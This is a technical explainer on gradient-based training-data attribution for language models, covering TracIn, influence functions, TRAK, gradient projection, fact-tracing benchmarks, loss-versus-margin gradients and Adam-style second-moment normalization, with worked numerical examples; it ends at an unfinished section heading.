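# Optimizer-aware and normalized gradients for tracing language model outputs to training data

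## Scoring training documents with projected gradients

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output of a machine-learning model. For a language model, the examples are documents, mostly web pages or passages cut from them, and the output is a piece of text that the model produced or might have produced. Some attribution methods use gradients. A gradient is the list of derivatives of a number, such as the model's error on one text, with respect to every parameter. Moving the parameters in the direction opposite the gradient reduces this error fastest, so two texts whose gradients point the same way push the parameters in the same direction.

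In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) looked for the training documents that led an 8-billion-parameter model to make predictions such as completing "Carleton College is located in the following country:" with "USA". The prompt and its completion together form the query. They had trained the model on C4, a collection of English web text with 160 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) in 365 million passages. The direct way to measure each passage's effect would be to retrain the model 365 million times, leaving out a different passage each time, but this is impractical when pretraining even once is expensive. Instead, one can use the existing model to compute a score for each passage.

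### From one training step to a score

Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on a text $z$, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. For a query, only the tokens of the completion count. Write $g_m$ for the gradient of the loss on document $m$ and $g_q$ for the gradient of the loss on the query. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training rule, takes one document and moves the parameters against its gradient, by an amount that the learning rate $\eta$ sets:

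$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_m .$$

If the move is small, the query's loss changes by roughly the dot product of its own gradient with the move:

$$L(q,\theta') - L(q,\theta) \;\approx\; g_q\cdot(\theta'-\theta) \;=\; -\eta\; g_q\cdot g_m ,$$

with an error of order $\eta^2$. A toy model with two parameters shows the scale of things. If $g_q=(2,-1)$, $g_m=(1,-3)$ and $\eta=0.01$, the dot product is 5 and the query's loss falls by 0.05, which lifts the probability of "USA" from 0.300 to about 0.315. A document with the opposite gradient, $(-1,3)$, would push the probability down by about as much.

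Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) turned this into an attribution method, TracIn, in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. In TracIn's ideal form, a training example's influence is the total drop in the query's loss over all the steps that used the example. Examples with positive influence are called proponents, and those with negative influence are called opponents. If every step uses a single example, the influences add up exactly to the drop in the query's loss over training, because each step's change in loss is attributed to only one example.

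Practice is less tidy. Real training steps use batches of $b$ examples, so each example gets its own dot product divided by $b$. Nobody stores the parameters at every step either, so the practical version reads gradients at a few saved checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_C$ and sums over them:

$$\text{TracInCP}(m,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} \eta_i\; g_m(\theta_i)\cdot g_q(\theta_i).$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that relying on selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy. The one-step approximation was accurate in a test by Garima and colleagues. On a network of 240,000 parameters that recognizes handwritten digits, the predicted and actual loss changes per step had a correlation of 0.978. But that network is far smaller than a language model, and agreement on single steps does not establish a document's effect over a whole training run.

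### Correcting for curvature

An older approach starts from a different thought experiment. Suppose training has reached a minimum of the total loss, and someone then gives document $m$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ and lets training settle again. How far do the parameters move? At the old minimum the gradients of all the documents balance. To restore the balance after the extra push $\varepsilon g_m$, the parameters must shift by $-\varepsilon H^{-1}g_m$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The query's loss then changes by

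$$-\varepsilon\; g_q^{\top} H^{-1} g_m .$$

This is the influence function, which Koh and Liang (2017) brought from robust statistics into modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Later papers often drop the minus sign, so that a high score marks a helpful document. The formula differs from the single SGD step only in replacing $\eta$ with $H^{-1}$. One document can barely move the parameters in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving them would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data. In flat directions, the same gradient moves them much further.

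The Hessian of an 8-billion-parameter model has $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. The derivation also assumes the model is at a minimum, but Garima and colleagues point out that people rarely train deep networks close to full convergence. They also object to measuring a page's influence by imagining it deleted. If a corpus contains many copies of a page, deleting one changes almost nothing, even though the copies together may have taught the model the fact.

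TRAK, the method of Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, gets around the size of the Hessian by working with compressed gradients and by estimating curvature from the gradients themselves. Let $\phi_i = P\,\nabla f_i$ be the gradient for example $i$ after multiplication by a random matrix $P$ that shortens it to $k$ numbers. Here $f$ is the output function, the scalar that one differentiates, which in TRAK is the margin $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and not the loss. Then

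$$\text{score}(m,q) = \phi_q^{\top} R^{-1} \phi_m\,(1-p_m), \qquad R=\sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^{\top},$$

where $p_m$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer on example $m$. The factor $1-p_m$ shrinks the score of an example that the model already gets right with confidence. $R$ is the gradient autocorrelation matrix. It takes only first derivatives to build and has $k\times k$ entries, and it stands in for the Hessian through what is known as the Gauss-Newton approximation. In directions where a great many examples have large gradients, $R$ is large and $R^{-1}$ scales the comparison down.

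Park and colleagues derived the formula by treating the network as a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients. The full method also averages over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and sets small scores to zero. Averaging over models takes little compute for an image classifier, but a pretrained language model usually has only one training run, so the later work uses the formula alone.

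### Compressing the gradients

A gradient has one entry per parameter. For an 8-billion-parameter model that makes 32 gigabytes per document, by the count of Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, and for all of C4 it would make nearly 12 million terabytes. Random projection is the way out. Fix one $k\times n$ matrix $P$, where $n$ is the number of parameters, fill it with random numbers of mean zero and variance $1/k$, and multiply every gradient by it. Averaged over draws of $P$, the product $P^{\top}P$ is the identity matrix, so

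$$(Pg_q)\cdot(Pg_m) = g_q^{\top}P^{\top}P\,g_m$$

has exactly $g_q\cdot g_m$ as its expected value, and a larger $k$ reduces the scatter around it. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 gives the guarantee that matters for ranking: with high probability, the dot products come through approximately intact. Chang and colleagues kept 65,536 numbers per passage, about one for every 120,000 parameters. Their index of C4 still filled 87 terabytes.

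The matrix $P$ does not depend on the query, so one pass over the corpus can compute, project and store every document's gradient in an index that can be reused for every query. Each new query requires one gradient, one projection and dot products with the stored vectors, which vector search engines already handle well. Without the index, each query would require recomputing the training gradients, which amounts to about one more pass of training. Choe and colleagues estimate that this often costs more than a million dollars for a large language model. However, the index is valid for only one set of parameters, so anyone who trains the model further has to rebuild it.

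Some methods skip the compression but need more computation for each query. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) nudge the model towards and away from the generated text and measure how the loss on each training sample changes. TracIn instead considers a step on the training sample and the resulting change in loss on the generated text. Since $g_q\cdot g_m$ is the same in either order, the two methods measure the same quantity to first order when the nudge is a small plain gradient step. But every new text requires another pass over the training samples.

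Building $P$ raises a problem of its own. For 8 billion parameters and about 4,000 projected dimensions, the matrix would take 128 terabytes, more than the whole C4 index. Two-sided projection avoids this by using the shape of the network. The weights of a layer with $b$ inputs and $a$ outputs form an $a\times b$ matrix, and so does the gradient $G$ with respect to them. Instead of flattening $G$ into one long vector, one multiplies it from both sides by small random matrices:

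$$\underbrace{P_{\text{out}}}_{\sqrt{k}\,\times\, a}\;\;\underbrace{G}_{a\,\times\, b}\;\;\underbrace{P_{\text{in}}^{\top}}_{b\,\times\,\sqrt{k}} \;\in\; \mathbb{R}^{\sqrt{k}\times\sqrt{k}} .$$

The result has $k$ entries when flattened. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model has a weight matrix of 4,096 by 16,384. With a target of $k=4{,}096$, the two small matrices for this weight matrix have 64 rows each and hold 1.3 million numbers in total, whereas a single matrix acting on the flattened gradient would hold 275 billion.

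There is a further saving. The gradient of a layer is a sum over the tokens of the text, $G=\sum_t \delta_t x_t^{\top}$, where $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$ and $\delta_t$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. It follows that

$$P_{\text{out}}\,G\,P_{\text{in}}^{\top}=\sum_t (P_{\text{out}}\delta_t)(P_{\text{in}}x_t)^{\top},$$

so the program can project the short vectors $\delta_t$ and $x_t$ first and never form $G$ at all. Garima and colleagues described the two-sided trick in an appendix in 2020, and showed that the dot product stays correct on average as long as the two random matrices are independent. Choe and colleagues developed it for language models under the name LoGRA, where the projection matrices for the 8-billion-parameter case come to about one gigabyte. Chang and colleagues group the 32 layers of their model into eight blocks and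 treat attention weights and feed-forward weights separately. That makes 16 groups with $64\times64$ numbers each, which is where the 65,536 comes from.

By 2026, reading gradients from disk had replaced computing them as the bottleneck. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, timed LoGRA on a thousand queries against 233,000 examples and found that loading stored gradients took 96% of the 211 seconds. They cut the total to 11 seconds by storing each layer's $\sqrt{k}\times\sqrt{k}$ block as the product of two thin vectors, and also built a reusable index for a 70-billion-parameter model over 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. The software library *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) runs several gradient methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters, though in a speed test that scored only 512 training sequences per run. The main remaining obstacle is the number of documents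 rather than model size, since 3.8 million examples is about a hundredth of C4.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that teach it

The question "Which documents made the model answer USA?" can refer to entailing documents or influential ones. An entailing document states or logically implies that Carleton College is in the United States, so a reader can use it to check the answer. Influential documents help explain the model's behavior, because their presence in training raised the probability of "USA". A page can be both, but a directory of other American colleges with "USA" at the end of every line might raise the probability considerably without mentioning Carleton. A page that states the fact directly may add nothing if the model had already learned it.

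In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) set up the first quantitative test of what they called fact tracing. They fine-tuned a language model on Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts they contain, selected facts that the model got right only after fine-tuning, and counted the sentences that express each fact as its true proponents. The method is sensible, but it assumes that a model learns a fact from sentences that state it.

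Park and colleagues tested that assumption on the same benchmark. Measured against the benchmark's labels, TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.42, compared with 0.09 for TracIn and 0.77 for BM25. Mean reciprocal rank measures how high the first correct document ranks. BM25 is a decades-old search formula that counts the words a document shares with the query, gives rare words more weight, and does not use the model. When Park and colleagues deleted the documents TRAK ranked highest and fine-tuned again, accuracy on the queries fell by 34%. It fell by 10% when they deleted BM25's top-ranked documents and by only 12% when they deleted the labelled true proponents.

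Park and colleagues suggest that a model may still answer correctly after losing every sentence labelled as the source of the answer because it can combine other facts (the largest pyramid is in Giza, Giza is in Egypt) or pick up a pattern of wording, so that "a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" helps it to produce "Korean". Labelling errors could also account for some of the gap, as could earlier training. Akyürek and colleagues note that the pretraining corpus of this model family includes all of Wikipedia, so the model may have had little left to learn from the labelled sentences. The experiment covers 50 queries on a small model, and the exact percentages may not carry over to pretraining. These limitations don't easily explain the ordering, though, because deleting the examples TRAK selected from the same fine-tuning set lowered accuracy three times as much as deleting the labelled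 sentences.

Even with newer models, gradient methods still trail BM25 at finding training examples that entail a fact. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes a rerun of the fact-tracing test with a training set of 6,708 examples. With Llama-3.2-1B, the best gradient method reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.317, compared with 0.797 for BM25. Finding a sentence that states a fact is largely a matter of matching names, which suits a keyword search method like BM25.

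Each goal therefore needs its own measures. Two of them grade a ranking by entailment. For each query $q$ in a set $Q$, let $\text{rank}_q$ be the position of the first entailing document in the method's list. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is

$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_q}.$$

If the first entailing document ranks 1st for one query, 4th for another and 20th for a third, MRR is $(1+0.25+0.05)/3\approx0.43$. MRR depends mostly on the very top of the list. Dropping from 1st to 2nd place lowers a query's reciprocal rank by 0.5, while dropping from 20th to 200th lowers it by 0.045. Chang and colleagues define recall@10 as the share of queries with at least one entailing document in the top ten, which is two out of three in this example.

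Scores from different papers need to be compared with care. In search research, recall usually means the share of all correct documents that a method finds. Akyürek and colleagues seem to use it in that sense, since they report a recall@10 of 8% and a precision of 99.5% on their synthetic data. They also ranked only a shortlist of the true proponents and about 300 distractors for each query, so their MRR is an upper bound on what the same method would reach over the full collection.

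The natural way to check influence is to delete documents and retrain, as Park and colleagues did, but this is infeasible at pretraining scale. Chang and colleagues instead use the tail-patch score. Starting from the final checkpoint with all training settings unchanged, they take one more training step on a single retrieved document and record the change in the probability of the target text. If the step raises the probability of "USA" from 0.300 to 0.309, the document scores +0.9%. They average the scores over the top ten documents for each query and then over all queries. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes a variant that takes a single step on a batch of the top 128 documents and measures the change in log-probability, so its scores are on a different scale.

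A tail-patch score measures how one more training step on a document would change the finished model, which may differ from the document's effect during training. A page that taught the model about Carleton early on may score close to zero because the model has little left to learn from it. The test is also similar to what gradient methods compute. The dot product $g_q\cdot g_m$ estimates the effect of one more step, and the tail patch takes that step. A good score shows that the estimate is still accurate after the projection and other approximations, but it is weaker evidence of how the document affected the model during training.

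### Where language models break the derivation

The derivation of the first-order score assumed that the parameters move by $-\eta g_m$, as they do under SGD. Large language models are trained with Adam, Adafactor and similar optimizers, which rescale each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Garima and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the formula should change with the optimizer, and the 2022 survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* calls the assumption of plain SGD on single examples unrealistic. In the fact-tracing experiments of Akyürek and colleagues, Adafactor had rescaled the updates, so the raw gradients did not match the steps the model took.

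A plain dot product also works best when documents have gradients with similar norms. It equals $\|g_q\|\,\|g_m\|\cos\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two gradients, so a document can score high because its gradient points in a similar direction to the query's or merely because its gradient is large. With $\|g_q\|=1$, a document with gradient norm 10 and cosine 0.1 scores 1.0, higher than a document with norm 1 and cosine 0.9. The problem is mild in classifiers, where Garima and colleagues found that misclassified examples, which have large gradients, appeared as strong proponents or opponents of a wide range of test examples, and filtered them out by hand. It is worse in web text because passages vary so much in length. Passages in C4 range from about a sentence to 2,048 tokens, and a passage's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so long passages tend to have large gradients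 regardless of their content.

Finally, TRAK's formula contains one probability per example, $p_m$. For an image classifier, this is the probability of the correct label. A language model makes a separate prediction at every token, and within a single passage the next token may be almost certain at one position and have a probability near one half at another. Park and colleagues handled text by adding up the margins of the individual tokens, which leaves open whether a factor such as $1-p_m$ should apply to each token's gradient before the sum or to the whole passage's gradient after it.

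## Which output to differentiate, token by token

Which documents a method finds depends heavily on whether it applies TRAK's factor $1-p_m$ to each token or to the passage as a whole.

### Three outputs for one token

For every token $j$ in its vocabulary, a language model computes a number $z_j$, the token's logit. The softmax rule $p_j = e^{z_j}/\sum_i e^{z_i}$ turns the logits into probabilities. Let $w$ be the token that actually comes next in the text, and $p$ its probability. Attribution methods differentiate one of three outputs:

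$$\text{loss}=-\log p,\qquad \text{margin}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}=z_w-\log\sum_{j\neq w}e^{z_j},\qquad \text{logit}=z_w .$$

As $p$ rises from 0.10 to 0.95, the loss falls from 2.30 to 0.05, close to its minimum of 0, while the margin rises from $-2.20$ to 2.94 and has no upper bound.

The shape of the output matters because gradient methods approximate it as linear around the trained parameters. Park and colleagues chose the margin because earlier theory and experiments had found that adding up a fixed contribution from each training example predicts it well. The margin $f$ is also convenient because the loss equals $\log(1+e^{-f})$, as in logistic regression, and statisticians have had a good formula since 1981 for the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression. Park and colleagues advise against linearizing the loss itself because it curves too much as a function of the margin.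 Chang and colleagues added the logit to the comparison because they hypothesized that it might be more linear and less noisy than the loss.

The choice is free only on the query's side, where one can ask what raised the margin, the logit or the log-probability of "USA". On the document's side, training has already settled the matter, since every training step follows the gradient of the loss. A method that computes margin gradients for its documents therefore has to convert them, and the chain rule gives the conversion factor $Q$:

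$$\nabla L = Q\,\nabla f,\qquad Q=\frac{dL}{df}.$$

For the margin, differentiating $\log(1+e^{-f})$ gives $Q=-1/(1+e^{f})=p-1$. TRAK uses $1-p$ instead, so that helpful documents get positive scores.

The conversion involves no approximation. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, prove it by comparing the derivatives with respect to each logit in turn. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and the model gives "USA" a probability of 0.3, "Canada" 0.5 and "France" 0.2. If "USA" is the target, the derivatives are:

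| Output | with respect to "USA" | "Canada" | "France" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log p$ (minus the loss) | 0.70 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| Margin | 1.00 | −0.71 | −0.29 |
| Logit | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the margin's row by $1-p=0.7$ gives the first row. Backpropagation applies the same linear map from logit gradients to parameter gradients for every output, so the same scaling makes the full gradients equal. A method that applies $Q$ to each token's margin gradient therefore computes the loss gradient indirectly.

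The same factor does not rescue the logit. Multiplying its row by 0.7 gives 0.70, 0 and 0, while the true gradient is

$$\nabla\log p=(1-p)\,\nabla z_w-\sum_{j\neq w}p_j\,\nabla z_j .$$

The logit version drops the sum over the other tokens, so it doesn't measure how a document can make "USA" more likely by making "Canada" less likely. It would also count a training step that raises all three logits by the same amount as support for "USA", even though that step leaves every probability unchanged.

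### One factor for the whole passage

The log-probability of a passage is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so its gradient is

$$\sum_t (1-p_t)\,\nabla f_t ,$$

with a separate factor for each token inside the sum. *DsDm* (2024), which used TRAK to choose pretraining data for language models, puts the factor outside. It adds up the margins of all the tokens, takes the gradient of the total and multiplies the passage's score by $1-\bar p$, where $\bar p$ is the average probability of the passage's tokens. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), a study of how the influence of data carries over between model sizes, also uses the average margin as the output for language models.

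A passage of two tokens with probabilities 0.95 and 0.10 shows the problem. The margin gradient is the gradient of $\log p$ divided by $1-p$, so the margin gradients for these tokens are 20 and 1.11 times as large as the gradients that training uses. The average probability is 0.525, so the shared factor is $1 - 0.525 = 0.475$.

| Weight relative to the gradient of $\log p$ | Token with $p=0.95$ | Token with $p=0.10$ |
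|---|---|---|
| Margin gradient alone | 20 | 1.11 |
| With its own factor (0.05 or 0.90) | 1 | 1 |
| With the shared factor (0.475) | 9.5 | 0.53 |

The easily predicted token is over-weighted by a factor of 18 relative to the hard one. Changing the shared factor would not help, because it multiplies both weights and leaves their ratio at 18. With $p=0.999$ instead of 0.95, the ratio would be 900.

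Yu and colleagues also derive bounds showing that, at the logits, a token's margin gradient always has a length between 1 and $\sqrt2$, however confident the model is. The length of the loss gradient shrinks in proportion to $1-p$. So a sum of margins gives every token roughly the same weight at the logits, whereas the loss weights a token by how far the model was from predicting it. Ordinary text has many nearly certain tokens, such as the end of a long name or a closing bracket. They hardly change the parameters during training, but in a sum of margins they count about as much as the word that names the country.

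The shared factor does little to distinguish passages either. Among the sentences that Chang and colleagues searched, $1-\bar p$ ranged only from 0.6 to 1.0 and had little effect on the results. The factor cancels out in methods that divide each document's gradient by its norm.

This weakness was easy to miss in the earlier fact-tracing test, where Park and colleagues had the model fill in a masked name. The sum of margins therefore covered only the few tokens of that name. When the name is one token long, a factor per token is the same as a factor per example.

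*DsDm* did get good results with the shared factor on full text. On its target tasks, 125-million-parameter models trained on the selected data matched a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on random data with more than ten times the compute. But *DsDm* scores passages by their effect on a whole task, over many target examples, and averages over four trained models, so noise that ruins the ranking for a single fact may largely average out.

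### Results on an 8-billion-parameter model

Chang and colleagues compared the options on 5,415 factual queries, searching 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for each one. When they moved $Q$ from the token level to the example level, MRR fell from 0.122 to 0.001 and recall@10 from 0.194 to 0.001.

They then kept $Q$ at the token level and varied the output. These runs also included the optimizer correction, the matrix $R$ and unit normalization.

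| Output | MRR | Recall@10 | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.295 | 0.406 | +0.87% |
| Margin | 0.293 | 0.403 | +0.87% |
| Logit | 0.288 | 0.388 | +0.71% |

In exact arithmetic the first two rows would be identical, so the gap of 0.002 in MRR presumably comes from the computation, such as rounding where $1-p$ is close to zero. The logit does almost as well at finding sentences that state the fact, but its tail-patch score is nearly a fifth lower. That fits the algebra, because the tail patch measures a change in probability, which depends on the competing tokens that the logit version ignores. The comparison covers one model and one kind of query, so the small differences in MRR are weak evidence. Chang and colleagues chose the loss, which scored slightly better and needs no conversion factor.

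Park and colleagues reported an MRR of 0.42 for TRAK on fact tracing, but they used shortlists with only 300 distractors per query. Chang and colleagues got a similar 0.401 when they copied that setting. When they ran their version of TRAK against all 19.6 million sentences, its MRR was 0.001 and its average tail-patch score was −0.02%.

Both numbers can be right. A sentence that outscores 299 out of every 300 others will usually come first or second among 300 typical distractors, but about 65,000 sentences will rank above it in the full collection. A test on a shortlist cannot distinguish this sentence from one that ranks first overall.

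Chang and colleagues blame the failure largely on the example-level factor and the lack of unit normalization. The figures support both causes, since the MRR with token-level factors is 0.122, still far below the 0.29 of the normalized versions. But the shortlist problem doesn't undermine Park and colleagues' deletion experiment. For each of their 50 facts, they removed the 500 examples that TRAK ranked highest in the whole training set of about 1.56 million, and accuracy fell. That training set was much smaller, and the model learned from it by filling in masked names, so the factor was averaged over only a few tokens.

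### Which tokens enter the gradient

When a model completes "Carleton College is located in" with "USA", Chang and colleagues want to find what made it answer "USA". They leave the prompt out of the query's gradient because including it would partly steer the search toward documents that help the model predict the prompt. For a training document, they sum over every token because the model trained on all of them.

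When the completion is one token, the query's own factor doesn't affect the ranking, because it multiplies every document's score by the same number. In a longer completion, the factor varies by token and can change the ranking. For example, if the model is unsure of "Addis" but nearly certain of "Ababa" once it has seen "Addis", the loss gradient concentrates on "Addis". A sum of margins would give the two words similar weight and would also retrieve documents that only help the model complete the name.

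Before any normalization, a document's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, so many weak matches can outweigh one strong match. If a sentence contributes 0.2 and a page repeats it 30 times, the page scores 6, while a page with one sentence that contributes 3 and no other matches scores 3.

Chang and colleagues found passages of this kind among their top results. For the prompt "Présent is in the following language:", the model wrongly answered "English". The third-ranked passage was many copies of a website notice about the languages in which an entry was available, and every copy contained "English". They suspect that such repetition adds up to a substantial score, especially when better documents score low because the model has already learned their content.

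The method divides each gradient by its length, which limits the advantage of long passages in general but does not remove the advantage of repetitive ones. The gradients of repeated sentences point in similar directions and add up, whereas those of a varied article point in many directions and partly cancel. Loss gradients should reduce this advantage somewhat, because a model that has just read a sentence several times will predict the next copy confidently, so later copies contribute little. With uncorrected margins, later copies would still contribute almost in full.

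### Scores for single tokens

Because a document's gradient is a sum over tokens, $g_m=\sum_t g_{m,t}$, one can split its score exactly:

$$g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_m=\sum_t g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_{m,t}.$$

Each term is the score of one token position. A high total might come from the word "USA" in a sentence about a college or from a hundred copies of a menu item, and the individual terms show which.

Some recent software computes these terms. The library from Liu and colleagues can keep a gradient as two lists of short vectors, the layer's inputs $x_t$ and the output derivatives $\delta_t$, without adding them up over the text. For one layer, the dot product of two gradients then becomes a sum over pairs of tokens,

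$$g_q\cdot g_m=\sum_s\sum_t\,(x_s\cdot x_t)(\delta_s\cdot\delta_t),$$

where $s$ runs over the query and $t$ over the document. This also shows which part of the query each document token matches. The number of pairs grows with the square of the text length, so for long texts the library may switch to the ordinary summed gradient when that is cheaper. Liu and colleagues note that Kronfluence, an older library for influence functions, offers token-level scores as well.

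Berdoz and colleagues score tokens without storing gradients. For each token of a training sample, they take the absolute difference between its log-probabilities under two versions of the model, one nudged towards the generated text and one nudged away from it. The highlighted text included the phrase "centered on the city of Rome" in one factual example and consisted of first-person narration in an example about style. Taking the absolute value hides whether the nudge towards the generated text made a token more or less likely. Because the method compares log-probabilities, tokens that the model already predicts with confidence will tend to score low, as they do with loss gradients.

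A token's score does not measure the effect of deleting that token. Yu and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work on influence functions that each token's term is only a local part of the gradient, because the network's internal state at one position already reflects the text before it. For example, "USA" may score highly only because "Carleton College" came earlier in the sentence.

Storage is the practical obstacle to indexing every token. The average passage in C4 has about 440 tokens, so an index with a projected gradient for each one would take about 440 times the 87 terabytes that Chang and colleagues needed. Explaining a handful of retrieved passages takes much less storage, since one can recompute their token scores on demand.

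### Leaving the factor out

Loss and margin are interchangeable only while the factor $1-p_t$ is in place. Yu and colleagues remove it and score documents with plain margin gradients. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so that the documents stating a fact were its only source. One of their tasks teaches the model made-up functions that each always return one made-up token. The task used 50 functions, with 50 documents for each and an equal number of distractor lines that imitate the wording of the queries. For each query, they counted how many of its 50 supporting documents ranked in the top 50.

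The plain dot product of loss gradients found 1% of them. Using margin gradients for the documents raised this to 35%. Keeping loss gradients but averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document gave 30%, and the two changes together gave 100%. Across six gradient methods and all the settings, the combination raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues attribute the gain to the model's confidence. A fine-tuned model can predict the token that states the fact with near certainty, so the loss gradient at that token almost vanishes. In a second task, about rules for sorting objects into queues, switching from the loss to the margin moved the highest scores from the names of the objects to the words that state the outcome. One supporting document rose from rank 1,499 to 12 out of 1,500.

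The improvement also appeared in a deletion test on the older fact-tracing benchmark of Akyürek and colleagues. Retraining without the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 8% when TRAK used the usual factor and by 40% when it didn't. For EK-FAC, an influence-function method that estimates curvature layer by layer, the drop grew from 30% to 46% with both changes. Most of the benefit came from the margin, since keeping only the top ten tokens changed the results by at most six points in either direction. TRAK's 8% is a low baseline, however. Park and colleagues measured a 34% drop on the same benchmark with scores averaged over ten models, so part of the gain may make up for using a single model.

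Averaging only the top tokens also requires choosing how many to keep. The sorting task needed more tokens than the function task, and an ordinary corpus has no known answers to tune this number against. Computing token scores for 500 documents and 200 queries raised the running time of a group of four projected-gradient methods from 0.38 to 1.02 hours on one GPU.

These results seem to contradict two earlier ones. When Park and colleagues left the factor out on a two-class image task, the correlation between TRAK's predictions and the outputs of retrained models fell from 0.499 to 0.391. Chang and colleagues got poor results with a shared factor that is nearly constant, and using such a factor is close to using none.

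The results may differ because the confident tokens play different roles in the two datasets. Yu and colleagues' documents are short, similar in length and written to teach one fact each. Many of the tokens the model now predicts confidently are the ones that taught it the fact, and their loss gradients at the end of training understate their earlier contribution. In a large collection of ordinary text, most confident tokens are unrelated to the query, so giving them full weight mainly adds noise. The largest pool in the invented-fact tests held 10,000 documents, compared with 19.6 million sentences in Chang and colleagues' search. Chang and colleagues report no result for margin gradients with unit normalization but no per-token factor, a comparison that would show whether Yu and colleagues' gain holds at that scale.

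## Dividing gradients by the optimizer's second-moment estimates

The output function determines how much each token contributes to a document's gradient, but not how much each parameter contributes to the comparison of two gradients. In a plain dot product, a few parameters whose gradients are usually large can outweigh all the others. The optimizer already estimates the typical size of each parameter's gradient during training, and attribution methods can reuse these estimates.

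### What Adam and Adafactor record

Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradients and one of their squares. If $g_t$ is the parameter's gradient on the batch at step $t$, the second average is

$$v_t=\beta_2\,v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2 .$$

This is the second-moment estimate, written $V$ below. With Adam's default of $\beta_2=0.999$, a gradient's weight in the average falls to 37% of its initial value after 1,000 steps, so $V$ mostly reflects the last few thousand. Squaring discards the sign, so a parameter whose gradient alternates between $+10$ and $-10$ ends up with $V=100$, as does one whose gradient is always 10. In both cases $\sqrt V=10$ is the typical size of the gradient. To make all parameters move by similar amounts, Adam divides each parameter's step by $\sqrt V+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

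The two averages triple the memory that the parameters need, as Shazeer and Stern (2018) point out in *Adafactor*. Their optimizer, Adafactor, saves most of this memory by keeping only the row sums $r_i$ and column sums $c_j$ of $V$ for each weight matrix. With $s$ as the sum of all entries, it estimates

$$V_{ij}\approx\frac{r_i\,c_j}{s}.$$

For a matrix of 4,096 by 16,384 weights, Adafactor stores 20,480 numbers instead of 67 million. Chang and colleagues trained their models with Adafactor, so their $V$ is stored in this compressed form.

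### How a few parameters dominate the dot product

Large gradients tend to occur in whole rows or columns of a weight matrix. If one entry of the input $x_t$ in a layer's gradient $\sum_t\delta_t x_t^{\top}$ is large at nearly every token, the column of weights it multiplies will have large gradients on nearly every document, whatever the document is about. Studies that Chang and colleagues cite found such outlier dimensions in transformers.

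Shazeer and Stern describe a second source of uneven gradient sizes. In the matrix with one row per vocabulary token, the rows for very frequent tokens tend to get much larger gradients than the rows for rare ones. Chang and colleagues leave the token embedding layer out of their gradients, which avoids at least the part of this problem that arises in that layer.

The dot product magnifies such differences because it multiplies two gradients. Suppose a model has three parameters with $V=(100,1,1)$. The first parameter's gradients are typically ten times as large as the others', so its products are typically a hundred times as large. If the gradients of unrelated documents are independent and average zero, the first parameter accounts for 99.98% of the variance of their dot products.

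The correction divides every entry of both gradients by that parameter's $\sqrt V$ before multiplying them:

$$\frac{g_q}{\sqrt V}\cdot\frac{g_m}{\sqrt V}=\sum_i\frac{g_{q,i}\,g_{m,i}}{V_i}.$$

Take a query with gradient $(5,1,0)$. Document A is relevant and has gradient $(2,1,0.2)$. Document B is long and irrelevant, with gradient $(30,0,4)$.

| Document | Products before division | Score | Products after division | Score |
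|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 + 1 + 0 | 11 | 0.1 + 1 + 0 | 1.1 |
| B | 150 + 0 + 0 | 150 | 1.5 + 0 + 0 | 1.5 |

Before the division, B's score is almost 14 times A's, entirely because of the first parameter. Yet the query's gradient there is only half the usual size for that parameter, so the match means little. After the division, most of A's score comes from the second parameter, where both A and the query have a gradient of ordinary size. B still scores higher because it is a long document and its rescaled gradient, $(3,0,4)$, has about five times the norm of A's. Rescaling the parameters doesn't correct for the overall size of a document's gradient, which requires a separate normalization. This example only illustrates the calculation and is not evidence about real gradients.

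The blog post *Explaining TrackStar from Right to Left*, about the method of Chang and colleagues, tests the division on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. It measures how often a training image of the same digit as the query scores higher than an image of a different digit, using gradients of unit length. After the author added large input features unrelated to the digit, this rate was 72.8% without the division and 95.4% with it. On the original images, however, the division lowered the rate from 100% to 95.4%. The author offers the experiment as an aid to intuition, not as evidence, but it does illustrate a real drawback of the division, which shrinks the contribution of parameters with large gradients even when they carry the relevant information.

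### Two reasons for the division

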